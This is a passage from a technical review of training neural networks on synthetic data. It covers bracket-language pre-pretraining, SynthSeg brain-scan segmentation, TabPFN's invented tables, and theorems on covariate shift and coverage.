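| k-Shuffle Dyck | Match each closing bracket to an earlier one | +1.3 |
| Brackets with markers | The same, with labels that show which pair belongs together | +0.9 |
| Cellular automaton | Work out a grid's next state from its last one | +1.2 |
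| Set | Repeat a list without its duplicates | −7.2 |

Most of these figures come from single runs, averaged over the four mixtures. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeats bracket training in several natural languages and reports that it doesn't always help.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found the Set task among their most useful, which conflicts with Yamaguchi and colleagues' result. After training on only 2.1 million tokens from simple programs like this one, their models needed just 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss on web text. The amount of synthetic training may explain the conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues' first stage used about a billion tokens, several hundred times as many, and Hu and colleagues had already found that too much training on a useful language does harm. Jiang and colleagues also trained their models only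 on the answers in each sequence and reset the part of the network that represents individual tokens before moving to text.

### Is fidelity unnecessary, or only harder to see?

These results show that pretraining requires neither realistic samples nor coverage, since no bracket string is close to an English sentence. But arbitrary data don't work. Random strings did harm, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests on small algorithmic problems, shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the whole benefit. Shuffling turns ([{])} into something like )([}{], which has the same symbols but no valid matching.

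When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. Together with the attention heads that Hu and colleagues traced from brackets to English, this suggests that the networks learn procedures they can reuse, beyond starting with weights of a convenient size. The order of training also matters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training a small model to track a stack of items helped it learn to answer questions that combine several facts, but only when this came before training on language.

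Invented data may instead work because they share abstract structure with real data. The case for this is fairly strong for images. Kataoka and colleagues chose fractals because many natural objects have repeating patterns, and fractals did better than two other formula-made datasets of similar size. Their network beat the ImageNet-pretrained one on classes that contain such patterns, such as maple trees and keyboards. Baradad and colleagues based their noise on decades of research into the statistics of photographs. Even their untrained GAN had filters and noise chosen to imitate those statistics. The designers therefore used knowledge of the real distribution to make their training sets, though the sets contained no photographs. Kataoka and colleagues also tested on real photographs to choose settings such as how much of the frame a fractal fills.

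The shared structure is harder to identify for text. Hu and colleagues proposed that brackets resemble the nested phrases of grammar. If so, training on brackets should help models tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It did in their experiments, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found a stable improvement in only one of twelve combinations of model size and data. The cellular automaton, whose patterns aren't nested, helped about as much as brackets.

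Yamaguchi and colleagues propose instead that the useful tasks teach a model to retrieve something from a specific earlier position. After bracket training, their models were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all twelve combinations, and the improvement was stable in seven. The Set task, by contrast, only requires knowing whether a symbol has already appeared. Jiang and colleagues have similar evidence from small models that had to find one value among thirty stored pairs. Bracket training raised the models' accuracy from about 10% to 98%.

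But retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Copying 123123 also requires looking back to an exact position, and Hu and colleagues found that training on it didn't help. They think this is because this type of network struggles to learn copying in a way that extends to longer strings. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest runs, the benchmark gain peaked at 1.6 points when retrieval was slightly worse than without brackets.

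Explaining the benefit by shared structure also risks circularity, because almost any two datasets share some structure, and researchers can always name it after an experiment succeeds. The grammar hypothesis was useful because it made a prediction that could fail. A weaker claim remains, that invented data help when predicting them takes operations that also help predict real data. Density, coverage and the inspection of single examples do not detect this kind of resemblance. FID may capture part of it for images, but nobody has an equivalent for text that predicts which formal language will work. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, note that their automaton data have statistics resembling those of natural language, and suggest tuning such data to the domain where the model will be used.

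The benefit may also depend on the data used after the first stage. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, the average gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. But their benchmarks test English comprehension and general knowledge, which a model trained on code would probably lack whether or not it had first trained on brackets. Jiang and colleagues measured loss directly on code and mathematics, and found savings of 33% for code and 14% for mathematics.

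### What only real data supply

In all the language experiments, invented data made up a small part of the training. It reduced the amount of real text a model needed, by nearly half at best, but didn't replace real text, because a model can't learn what words mean from brackets.

With images, the gap is easiest to see when the network's weights are never trained on photographs. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained networks on abstract patterns from small graphics programs. To add variety, they used the colour regions of one pattern as a stencil for combining two others, then blended the resulting images. Without fine-tuning, each network classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's features with those of stored, labelled photographs and taking the majority label among the nearest.

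| Training images | ImageNet | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 11.2% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Abstract patterns | 37.9% | 75.2% | 27.1% | 48.7% |
| Places | 47.3% | 59.5% | 19.1% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 83.4% | 55.2% | 64.5% |

The network trained on abstract patterns recognised flowers and birds better than the Places network, which was trained on real photographs of places, so real data from the wrong domain aren't always the better choice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the Places network uses capacity on associations between scenes that don't help it tell flowers apart. The ImageNet network, whose training images overlap with all four tasks, was far ahead on each. On ten collections of medical images, the network trained on patterns beat the ImageNet network on three and came within 3 points of it on four, but trailed by more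 than 10 points on three collections of organ scans. *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) reports that synthetic pretraining sets fall especially far behind real ones when the task is generating images rather than recognising them.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced many of the errors to objects whose parts look different from each other. A network trained on photographs gives the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel similar features because they often appear together in its training images. The network trained on patterns separates the bicycle from its background but represents the hub and spokes as unrelated. Given an image of a weighing scale, it distinguished the metal body, the dial and the hand, and retrieved a photograph that had similar-looking regions but belonged to another class.

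## Training data made broader than reality: brain scans and tables

SynthSeg for brain scans and TabPFN for tables are trained on synthetic data and applied to real inputs without fine-tuning, unlike the networks pretrained on fractals or brackets. Their training data was designed to vary more widely than real data, so that real inputs would fall within its range.

### Domain randomization

This technique, called domain randomization, comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. On real images, the network was accurate to 1.5 cm, even with distracting objects present or the target partly hidden. A robot then used the network to grasp objects in clutter. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with a network trained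 only on simulated colour images.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes the idea using an observation o(x, e), where x stands for relevant properties, such as an object's position, and e for irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The designer draws e at random, independently of x, and trains the network to minimise its average loss over all combinations. This encourages the network to ignore e, which helps only if the correct label doesn't depend on e. For example, randomising the colours of traffic lights in a simulator would remove most of what distinguishes stop from go.

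According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), designers usually build a simulator that is close to the real environment and calibrate it against the physical system. They randomise it only after calibration, so that the random range covers real variation.

### From an anatomy map to an artificial scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can produce several kinds of image, called contrasts, of the same brain. White matter is brighter than grey matter in a T1 scan and darker in a T2 scan. To segment a scan, a network assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to a structure such as the hippocampus, so that researchers can measure the structure's volume. A network trained on T1 scans may learn that bright voxels are white matter, and then fail on T2 scans. Resolution also varies, because hospitals often take a few thick slices where researchers would scan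 the whole brain at 1 mm.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a segmentation network without showing it any real scans. They generated each training image as follows:

1. Choose one of 1,020 anatomy maps at random. Each map comes from a real person's brain and records which structure occupies each voxel, but not how bright the voxel is.
2. Rotate, scale, shear and shift the map, then warp it smoothly.
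3. For each structure, draw an average brightness between 0 and 255 and a spread between 0 and 35. Give each voxel in the structure a random brightness from the normal distribution with that average and spread.
4. Multiply the image by a smooth random field, which imitates the uneven brightness that scanners produce, and distort the brightness scale.
5. Pick a slice direction, spacing and thickness, blur the image and reduce its resolution to match, then resample it to 1 mm.

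The network is trained to recover the deformed map from the image. White matter might have an average brightness of 200 and grey matter 90 in one image, then 40 and 170 in the next. Brightness alone can't identify a tissue, so the network has to use shape, position and the boundaries between regions. Training ran for 300,000 steps, with a newly generated image at each step.

The synthetic scans' labels are correct even when the maps are imperfect, because the program generates each scan from its map. People drew only 20 of the maps by hand, and software produced the other 1,000 from real scans. If the software misplaced the edge of the hippocampus, the map would be wrong for the original scan but would still match the synthetic one.

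### Accuracy on real scans

Billot and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. If a network marks 100 voxels as hippocampus, the reference also marks 100, and 80 voxels are in both outlines, the score is 0.8.

The table compares SynthSeg with a network of the same design trained on real T1 scans, and with the better of two methods that adapt such a network to each new kind of scan without new labels. SynthSeg used the same weights for every kind of scan.

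| Real test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | Adapted to the new scans | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same collection as the hand-labelled training scans | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
| T1, an Alzheimer's study | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| T1, a mixture of seven datasets | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| T1, eight people with hand-drawn labels | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| T2 | – | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton density | – | 0.80 | 0.84 |
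| FLAIR, slices 5 mm apart | – | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CT, slices 3 mm apart | – | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Because it ignores typical brightness, SynthSeg scored 0.03 lower than the T1 network on scans like those used to train that network. It was slightly ahead on the other T1 collections. On other contrasts, Billot and colleagues consider the T1 network unusable, and SynthSeg had a larger lead over the adapted networks. Its advantage was largest on CT, which uses X-rays instead of magnetic resonance, though that test had only six scans.

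For most test sets, the reference outlines came from FreeSurfer, a standard brain-imaging package, instead of a human expert. Billot and colleagues therefore treat scores above 0.85 on those sets as equally good, so a difference between 0.87 and 0.88 means little. They also used real validation scans, including T2 scans from three people, to help choose SynthSeg's settings. The proton-density, FLAIR and CT results are therefore better evidence than the T2 results that the method works on contrasts its designers hadn't used for tuning.

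A better test of usefulness is whether the outlines support a medical finding. The hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and Billot and colleagues measured its volume in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. They calculated an effect size by dividing the difference in average volume between the groups by the spread within them. The effect size was 1.38 with FreeSurfer on detailed T1 scans. With SynthSeg, it was 1.40 on the same scans and 1.24 on FLAIR scans of the same people, where the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices. With an older statistical method that also adapts to any contrast, it was only 0.53 on the FLAIR scans.

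FreeSurfer now includes the trained model. Billot and colleagues intended it for the large archives of hospital scans that existing tools can't process, but they left careful testing on tumours and other pathologies to later work.

### Realistic brightness against random brightness

Billot and colleagues also trained versions of SynthSeg on narrower sets of images. Some of these versions were separate networks for each test set, trained on images that imitated its contrast and resolution. A point is 0.01 on the Dice scale.

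| Change to the training images | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Resolution matched to the test scans | −1.4 points |
| Contrast and resolution matched to the test scans | −2.6 points |
| Average brightness from 10 to 240, spread from 1 to 25 | Almost none |
| Average brightness from 50 to 200, spread from 1 to 15 | −2.1 points |
| No uneven-brightness field | −3.7 points |
| No deformation of the anatomy | −4.3 points |

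One network trained on images of every kind therefore did better than specialised networks trained on more realistic images. Billot and colleagues suggest this is partly because random settings make the network less dependent on the simulator's simplifying assumptions, such as that brightness within each structure is normally distributed. They also suggest that varying training data beyond what is realistic can help a network generalise, which agrees with other evidence.

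The more realistic images were still crude. They matched each structure's typical brightness in the target scans and the spread around it, but the voxels within a structure were random noise. The comparison shows that matching a few statistics works worse than randomising them. It doesn't show how SynthSeg would compare with a network trained on synthetic scans that are realistic in every respect.

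Varying the anatomy mattered at least as much as varying the brightness, but the anatomical variation had to include real differences between people. A network trained on a single map scored between 0.68 and 0.80, and for most test sets five hand-drawn maps did as well as twenty. But all the hand-drawn maps came from one collection. Adding the 1,000 automatic maps, half of them from a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, raised the score by about 2 points on the sets with older people. The score rose by 4.7 points for the 30 people in the Alzheimer's study with the largest ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Randomly warping the twenty hand-drawn maps evidently didn't produce enough brains like theirs.

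Any tissue missing from the maps is also missing from the training images. This became a problem when Billot and colleagues applied the method to hearts, because their maps labelled only the chambers, the heart muscle and the main vessels. They filled in the rest by grouping the voxels of the matching real scans by brightness, which split the background into three to ten regions. Using 13 maps, all from MRI scans, they trained a network that averaged 0.84 on MRI scans and 0.88 on CT scans.

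### A hundred million invented tables

Tables, unlike brain scans, have no subject in common. A column of numbers might be blood pressure in one table and melting points in another, so what a network learns about a column in one table is of little use in the next. Analysts therefore usually fit a new model to each table. They most often use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions.

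Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a single network, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables. Given a table in which only some rows have labels, TabPFN infers from those rows how the label depends on the other columns and fills in the missing labels.

Each table comes from its own structural causal model, a set of variables in which some determine others. The program draws a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It then computes each variable zᵢ as fᵢ(its direct causes, εᵢ), where εᵢ is random noise. The functions are also random, and include small neural networks with random weights, decision trees, and functions that turn numbers into categories.

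To make a row, the program assigns random numbers to the variables that have no causes, then follows the graph to compute each remaining variable from its causes. It picks some variables at random as the table's columns and one as the label, and hides the rest. A column can therefore be a cause of the label or an effect of it, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. The program may also distort the columns, round their values into bins or delete some entries to imitate flaws in real tables.

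In a small example with the noise left out, a hidden variable u determines two columns, A = 2u and B = u². The label is "yes" if A + B is greater than 1.

| u (hidden) | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | no |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | yes |
| −1 | −2.0 | 1.00 | no |

During training, the network receives A and B for every row but the labels for only some rows. Its loss falls as it gives more probability to the hidden labels. The next table has a different graph, functions and number of columns, so the network has to learn a general method for finding rules rather than memorise the rule from this one.

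This is few-shot learning from invented tasks. TabPFN's practice problems resemble the practice episodes that Wang and colleagues used, but contain no real data.

### Predicting a real table in one pass

A user gives TabPFN a whole real table at once. The network represents each cell separately and combines it first with the other cells in its row, then with those in its column. It makes predictions for the unlabelled rows in one pass, without changing its weights.

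Hollmann and colleagues interpret this as approximate Bayesian prediction, in which the program that makes the tables determines how plausible each rule is before the network receives any data. Suppose half the invented tables followed the rule "yes if x is positive" and half "yes if x is negative", with 10% of labels flipped at random. Given one labelled row, with x = 1 and the label "yes", an ideal network would give the first rule a weight of 90%. For a new row with x = 2, it would predict "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. TabPFN does something similar with a vast number of possible rules.

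Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 real classification datasets and 28 real regression datasets (in which the label is a number) from two public benchmarks. Each dataset had at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They split each one ten times into 90% training rows and 10% test rows, and gave the competing methods up to four hours to tune their settings. They measured how reliably each method ranked cases of a class above other cases for classification, and the size of its errors for regression. They then rescaled the results for each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0.

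| Method | Classification, default | Classification, tuned | Regression, default | Regression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds on a classification dataset and still outperformed tuned CatBoost, its strongest single competitor. It also matched the accuracy of default CatBoost with half as many training rows. The rescaling makes the differences look larger than they are, since a gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the distance between the best and worst methods, not ten percentage points of accuracy. Hollmann and colleagues expected conventional methods to remain better on larger tables and on regression problems with many abrupt jumps.

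### The 2026 versions, and training on real tables

The 2023 version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows, and the version Hollmann and colleagues tested in 2025 handled 10,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the 2025 version as the first model of its kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from TabPFN's developer Prior Labs, presents a version released in September that accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns.

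TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced. The mode that uses the most computation beat the best conventional method there on 96% of the train-test splits. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, ran these tests itself, and two of TabArena's creators, Purucker and Hutter, also helped create TabPFN.

Training can also include real tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN, a version that takes the 2025 network trained on synthetic tables and, without changing its architecture, continues training it on real ones. In principle, real tables could correct wrong proportions in the synthetic ones, such as too many abrupt rules or too few near-duplicate columns.

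Hollmann and colleagues had already found that extra training helps most when the data resembles the final task. Fine-tuning TabPFN on sine curves made it predict other sine curves more accurately, and the improvement grew as the two sets of curves became more alike. The demonstration was small and its curves were also artificial, so it doesn't show how much real tables add.

Training on real tables also raises problems that synthetic tables avoid, including privacy, copyright and the risk that the training data already contains a public test table. Prior Labs trained a later version, TabPFN-2.6, only on synthetic tables and cites avoiding this leakage as an advantage. The credit-risk review lists TabPFN-3 as trained on synthetic data too.

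### What the two systems keep from reality

SynthSeg trains on a range of brightness that no real scanner produces, and TabPFN trains on tables with columns like A and B, which no real table has. The designers of both systems gave up realistic appearance and proportions but kept the structure that links the input to its label. For SynthSeg, this structure is the shape and arrangement of the parts of the brain, copied from real people. For TabPFN, it is more abstract. Its designers assumed that columns come from certain general kinds of cause and effect, with noise and missing values, without copying any particular table.

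In *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) review several uses of synthetic data and count both approaches among those where the synthetic distribution Q needn't match the distribution of the data at hand. They warn that widening Q relies on strong prior knowledge about which variations are meaningful, and that badly chosen variations may add false patterns. For systems like TabPFN, they write, success depends critically on "the realism and diversity of the synthetic tasks". If the invented tasks poorly reflect the processes behind real data, the methods a network learns from them may not transfer.

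"Realism" here refers to how the data arise, not how individual rows look. An invented table with meaningless columns can be realistic in this sense if its label depends on those columns in a way that real labels depend on theirs. Abdel-Azim and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which aspects of the invented tasks are essential for transfer, and that theoretical guarantees for systems trained on them remain limited. They also note that these systems mainly make predictions, and that methods for using them to estimate quantities with valid uncertainty still need to be developed.

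### When the range misses reality

The example with two rules shows why leaving a rule out of the invented tables is worse than including too many. Suppose the true rule in a real table is "yes if x is between −1 and 1", which neither half of the invented tables follows. The labelled rows are x = ±0.5, both "yes", and x = ±2, both "no". Each of the two known rules gets two of the four rows right, so they keep equal weights, and an ideal network gives "yes" a probability of 50% for every new row. More rows in the same pattern wouldn't change this, because a rule that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data.

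By contrast, a rule that starts with a small weight can recover quickly. Suppose the true rule is one of a hundred equally common ones. Each time it gets a row right that the other 99 get wrong, its odds rise ninefold, so three such rows raise its weight from 1% to about 88%. A wide range therefore requires a few extra labelled rows, while no number of rows can repair a gap in the range. This also follows more generally from the theorems on coverage. A trained network only approximates this ideal updating and may do better or worse on rules outside its range.

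SynthSeg's results show the same asymmetry. Narrowing the brightness range slightly barely changed the score, so the extra width did no measurable harm. Narrowing it enough that it might exclude brightness values found in real scans lowered the score by 2.1 points.

Standard benchmarks for tables divide the rows at random, so the training and test rows come from the same distribution. In practice, a model might have to predict for a new hospital or a later year. According to Prior Labs, Purucker and colleagues found in 2026 that even the best models of this type fell behind tuned conventional models on such tasks, as well as on very large tables and on columns with very many categories.

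Prior Labs responded partly by making the invented tables for TabPFN-3.5 more realistic, with more columns, categorical columns with many values, and test rows from groups absent from the training rows. The new version did better on all three kinds of data. On grouped data and data ordered in time, it matched the best conventional methods for tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned neural networks still led when larger tables were included. Prior Labs also doubled the network's width and changed how it represents each cell, so the improvement can't be credited to the invented tables alone.

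Results on medical records are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scores slightly higher than XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method, on small tables about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), though these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. It scores clearly lower on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792). The cause might be the size of the tables, or relationships in hospital data that the invented tables rarely contain. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also finds that tabular foundation models have no general advantage over conventional methods in medicine.

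## What can be proved about training on a different distribution, and what a few real examples can check

The SynthSeg experiments and the example with two rules both suggest that leaving a gap in the training data does more harm than making the data too broad. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk prove theorems that help explain this for binary classifiers.

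### One labelling rule for both distributions

The theorems assume that any given input has the same label probabilities under P and Q. If 80% of real patients with a certain set of test results have a disease, then so do 80% of synthetic patients with those results. P and Q may differ only in how often each input occurs (covariate shift), so any failure the theorems predict comes from that difference. Assuming equal label probabilities amounts to assuming that the synthetic labels are correct, so the theorems don't apply to a generator that returns a bird for "crane" when the label means the machine.

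The best possible classifier chooses the more likely label for every input. The theorems put an upper limit on a classifier's excess error, which is how much more often it is wrong than this ideal classifier.

### When synthetic data cover the real inputs

If training and test data come from the same distribution, the excess error is at most a constant times √(ε + C/√n). Here n is the number of training examples, C depends mainly on the flexibility of the model, and ε measures how far the best available model is from the true label probabilities. If ε is zero, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many examples.

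Odunlami and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for a model trained on Q and tested on P if the density ratio is bounded, meaning that no input is more than a fixed number of times more likely under P than under Q. Suppose synthetic points are spread evenly over a disk, and real points over a ring that covers a quarter of the disk. Real points are then four times as dense in the ring as synthetic ones, so the ratio is 4, and about 250 of every 1,000 synthetic points fall in the ring. The ratio also limits the error rate on real points. A classifier that misclassifies 2% of the disk misclassifies at most 8% of the ring, even if all its mistakes fall there.

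In an experiment by Odunlami and colleagues, networks trained on a disk and networks trained on a ring improved at comparable rates when tested on the ring. With small training sets, the results of the disk-trained networks varied much more, because the number of training points that landed in the ring depended on chance. The researchers therefore advise developers to generate many more synthetic examples than the number of real ones they would collect.

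The model still learns if the density ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average over Q. In that case, however, halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples.

Nobody can verify either condition for photographs. GANs and VAEs turn a fairly short list of random numbers into a picture, so the set of pictures they can produce probably has a lower dimension than the set of real pictures. If so, nearly all real pictures lie outside it. The situation is less clear for diffusion models, which may give every possible picture some probability.

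### When they miss some of the real inputs

Suppose Q gives zero probability to a region where real inputs occur. A classifier could follow the correct rule everywhere else and reverse it in that region. If the model is flexible enough to approximate this classifier closely, some setting of its parameters has nearly the lowest possible error on synthetic data and nearly the highest possible error in the region. No amount of synthetic data can rule this setting out, because it gives the same answers as a good classifier on everything Q can produce.

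The harm depends on the share of real inputs that fall in the gap. If that share is 10%, reversing the rule there adds at most ten percentage points to the overall error. If P and Q don't overlap at all, every real input falls in the gap, and the error can approach 100% when labels are free of noise.

A small distance between P and Q doesn't prevent this. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 500 synthetic points lie on a line at 0, 0.002, 0.004, ..., 0.998, and 500 real points lie at 0.001, 0.003, ..., 0.999. The correct label is "yes" above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Moving every synthetic point 0.001 to the right produces the real set, so the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. But the two sets share no points, so a classifier can be right on every synthetic point and wrong on every real one. Finer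 grids would make the distance arbitrarily small without changing this worst case.

### Limiting how fast the classifier can change

The bad classifier on the grid has to change its answer at almost every step of 0.001. A Lipschitz condition limits how fast the classifier's score can change with the input, which rules this out. Suppose a positive score means "yes", and the score can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. If a synthetic point has a score of 1, the score stays positive at every point less than 0.1 away, so any real point that close also gets a "yes".

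Odunlami and colleagues apply a similar limit to the true rule, whose score is the log-odds of the label. Around each synthetic point x where the classifier agrees with the ideal one, they draw a ball of radius

min{|f(x)|/L, |f\*(x)|/L\*},

where f is the classifier's score, f\* is the true log-odds, and L and L\* are the fastest rates at which these can change. Neither the classifier's answer nor the correct one can change inside the ball. The excess error on real data is therefore at most the share of real inputs that lie outside all the balls. This holds even if P and Q don't overlap.

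Suppose the labels on the grid are slightly random, with log-odds of 4(x − 0.5), and the classifier has learned this score exactly. The ball around each synthetic point then extends to x = 0.5. Together the balls contain all 500 real points, so the classifier has no excess error on them. A classifier whose scores are all close to zero could still change its predicted label between neighbouring points without exceeding the limit, but its balls would be tiny and the bound would guarantee little.

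A developer can't calculate this bound, because she doesn't know the true log-odds or how fast they change. A second bound adds a multiple of the Wasserstein distance to the terms under the square root, so a small distance helps under a Lipschitz condition. But a stricter limit on the classifier may make it fit the true rule less well, which raises ε.

### Between covered and uncovered

Real inputs can lie among the synthetic ones even when the generator has zero probability of producing any of them exactly. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) study this case in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, also assuming that P and Q share a labelling rule.

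Suppose 10,000 synthetic points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and real inputs are spread evenly along a straight line across its middle. The line has no area, so the synthetic points almost certainly all miss it, and the worst-case theorem applies. Yet a real input away from the edges has about 79 synthetic points within a distance of 0.05, and about 20 within 0.025. With 10,000 real points instead, it would have about 1,000 and 500 within those distances. Each halving of the distance doubles the ratio of real to synthetic points.

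Kpotufe and Martinet measure this growing scarcity with the transfer exponent. It is 1 in this example, 0 when the density ratio is bounded, and infinite when some real inputs have no synthetic ones near them. If label probabilities change smoothly, a classifier that copies the labels of nearby examples can learn from synthetic data whenever the exponent is finite, but it learns more slowly as the exponent rises. Real labels speed up learning only if they far outnumber the synthetic ones when the exponent is 0, while synthetic labels contribute almost nothing when it is infinite. No learner could improve on these rates, even given both input distributions exactly.

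The exponent depends on which distribution is used for training and which for testing. A classifier can learn about the line from synthetic data that fill the square, but not about the square from synthetic data that lie on the line. An ordinary distance between the distributions misses this difference because it is the same in both directions. The result supports training on a wider range of data than reality contains, as Billot and colleagues did, and counts against generators whose output covers less than the real data.

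### Copies of ImageNet photographs

The worst-case theorem shows that bad classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. Odunlami and colleagues looked for evidence of both, using 10,400 ImageNet photographs from eight classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and Flux.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each generated a picture from every caption. A fourth generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, made only 1,000 pictures because it needs so much computation. The 32,200 generated pictures have roughly the same content as the photographs, so differences in subject matter can't explain much of the results.

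P and Q are completely separate, in the theorem's sense, if and only if some rule can always tell real inputs from synthetic ones. A classifier built on V-JEPA, a vision model that had not trained on ImageNet, came close to always telling them apart for all four generators. Odunlami and colleagues infer that the real and generated images may have mostly separate supports. The evidence is suggestive, but a finite sample can't prove this. A faint, regular trace left by the generator would also be enough to identify its images, without making the bears in them any less useful for training.

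They then deliberately built a bad classifier by training a network on generated images with correct labels and real photographs with inverted ones. It was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated images and on up to 99.25% of real ones. The network only has to recognise the class, detect whether the image is real, and reverse its answer if it is. If the generated images had covered the real ones, the correct and inverted labels would have conflicted as the sample grew, and no network could have fit both.

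Ordinary training didn't produce anything like this. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated images alone, and the architectures with higher error on generated test images also tended to have higher error on real ones. When Qwen-Image generated the images, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real ones (r² = 0.92). The relation was weaker for the other generators.

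This correlation helps a developer choose between architectures trained on one generator's images, but not between generators. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' comparison, the network trained on Qwen-Image's output did better on its own generator's images than the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's, but far worse on photographs.

Simpler experiments suggest when ordinary training succeeds. Odunlami and colleagues started with identical real and synthetic disks, each divided into two classes by a straight boundary, and gradually moved the synthetic disk away. When they moved it across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real points rose steeply to the level of guessing. At one intermediate position, the best runs were still as good as possible and the worst were no better than chance. When they moved the disk along the boundary, both classes stayed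 in the training data, and the median run still did much better than guessing after the disks had separated completely, though results varied widely between runs. A developer usually doesn't know which way her synthetic data have shifted, and low error on those data doesn't reveal the direction.

For reliability, the worst case matters mainly as a warning about small gaps in the synthetic data. A few photographs would expose a classifier that gets 99% of them wrong. But if a classifier fails only on a kind of input that makes up 1% of real cases, a random sample of 200 real cases will contain two such inputs on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The classifier's confidence on those inputs is no more reliable than its answers, because no synthetic example has tested it there. Odunlami and colleagues conclude that developers need real data for validation and for choosing between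 models. They attribute the difference between the typical and worst cases to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, but why the difference is so large remains an open question.

### An older bound, without the shared rule

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume that P and Q share a labelling rule. Apart from a correction for small samples, they show that a classifier's error on P is at most the sum of three quantities:

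- its error on Q;
- the divergence term, which is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree;
- λ, the combined error on P and Q of the single classifier of that type that does best on both together.

In the grid example, the bound depends heavily on the type of classifier. If every classifier cuts the line at a threshold, two of them disagree only on the points between their thresholds. The numbers of synthetic and real points in any such interval differ by at most one out of 500, so the divergence term is 0.002. With noise-free labels, λ is zero because a cut at 0.5 classifies both sets correctly. A threshold classifier with no errors on synthetic points is therefore wrong on at most 0.2% of real ones. If the type also includes the classifier that gets every real point wrong, the divergence term rises to 1 and the bound guarantees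 nothing.

A developer can estimate how far apart P and Q are without any labels by training a classifier to tell real inputs from synthetic ones. If it gets 95% of each right, the divergence term for that type of classifier is at least about 0.9. The bound is therefore almost useless for networks like the one that separated the ImageNet photographs from their copies, even though the errors of ordinarily trained networks on the two kinds of image moved together. Nguyen and colleagues' few-shot bound is less pessimistic because it compares the outputs of one particular classifier.

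The last quantity, λ, is harder to estimate because it requires real labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough of these to estimate it well wouldn't need the other data. Ignoring λ is risky because, as *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out, a method can make two distributions match and keep its error on the training data low while mapping inputs of one class onto another, such as real cats onto synthetic dogs. The paper proposes a bound that relies on a Lipschitz condition and on gaps between classes. Like the bound from Odunlami and colleagues, it can guarantee correct answers where the training distribution has no density. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises another bound because its term for changes in the labelling rule requires the true labels of inputs outside the supports.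 Researchers can therefore calculate that term only for invented tasks.

### Combining real and synthetic data

Ben-David and colleagues also consider a developer who has a few labelled examples from P. She can minimise a weighted average of two errors, with weight α on the error on real examples and 1 − α on the error on examples from the other distribution. The α that minimises their bound is higher when she has more real examples or when the distributions are further apart.

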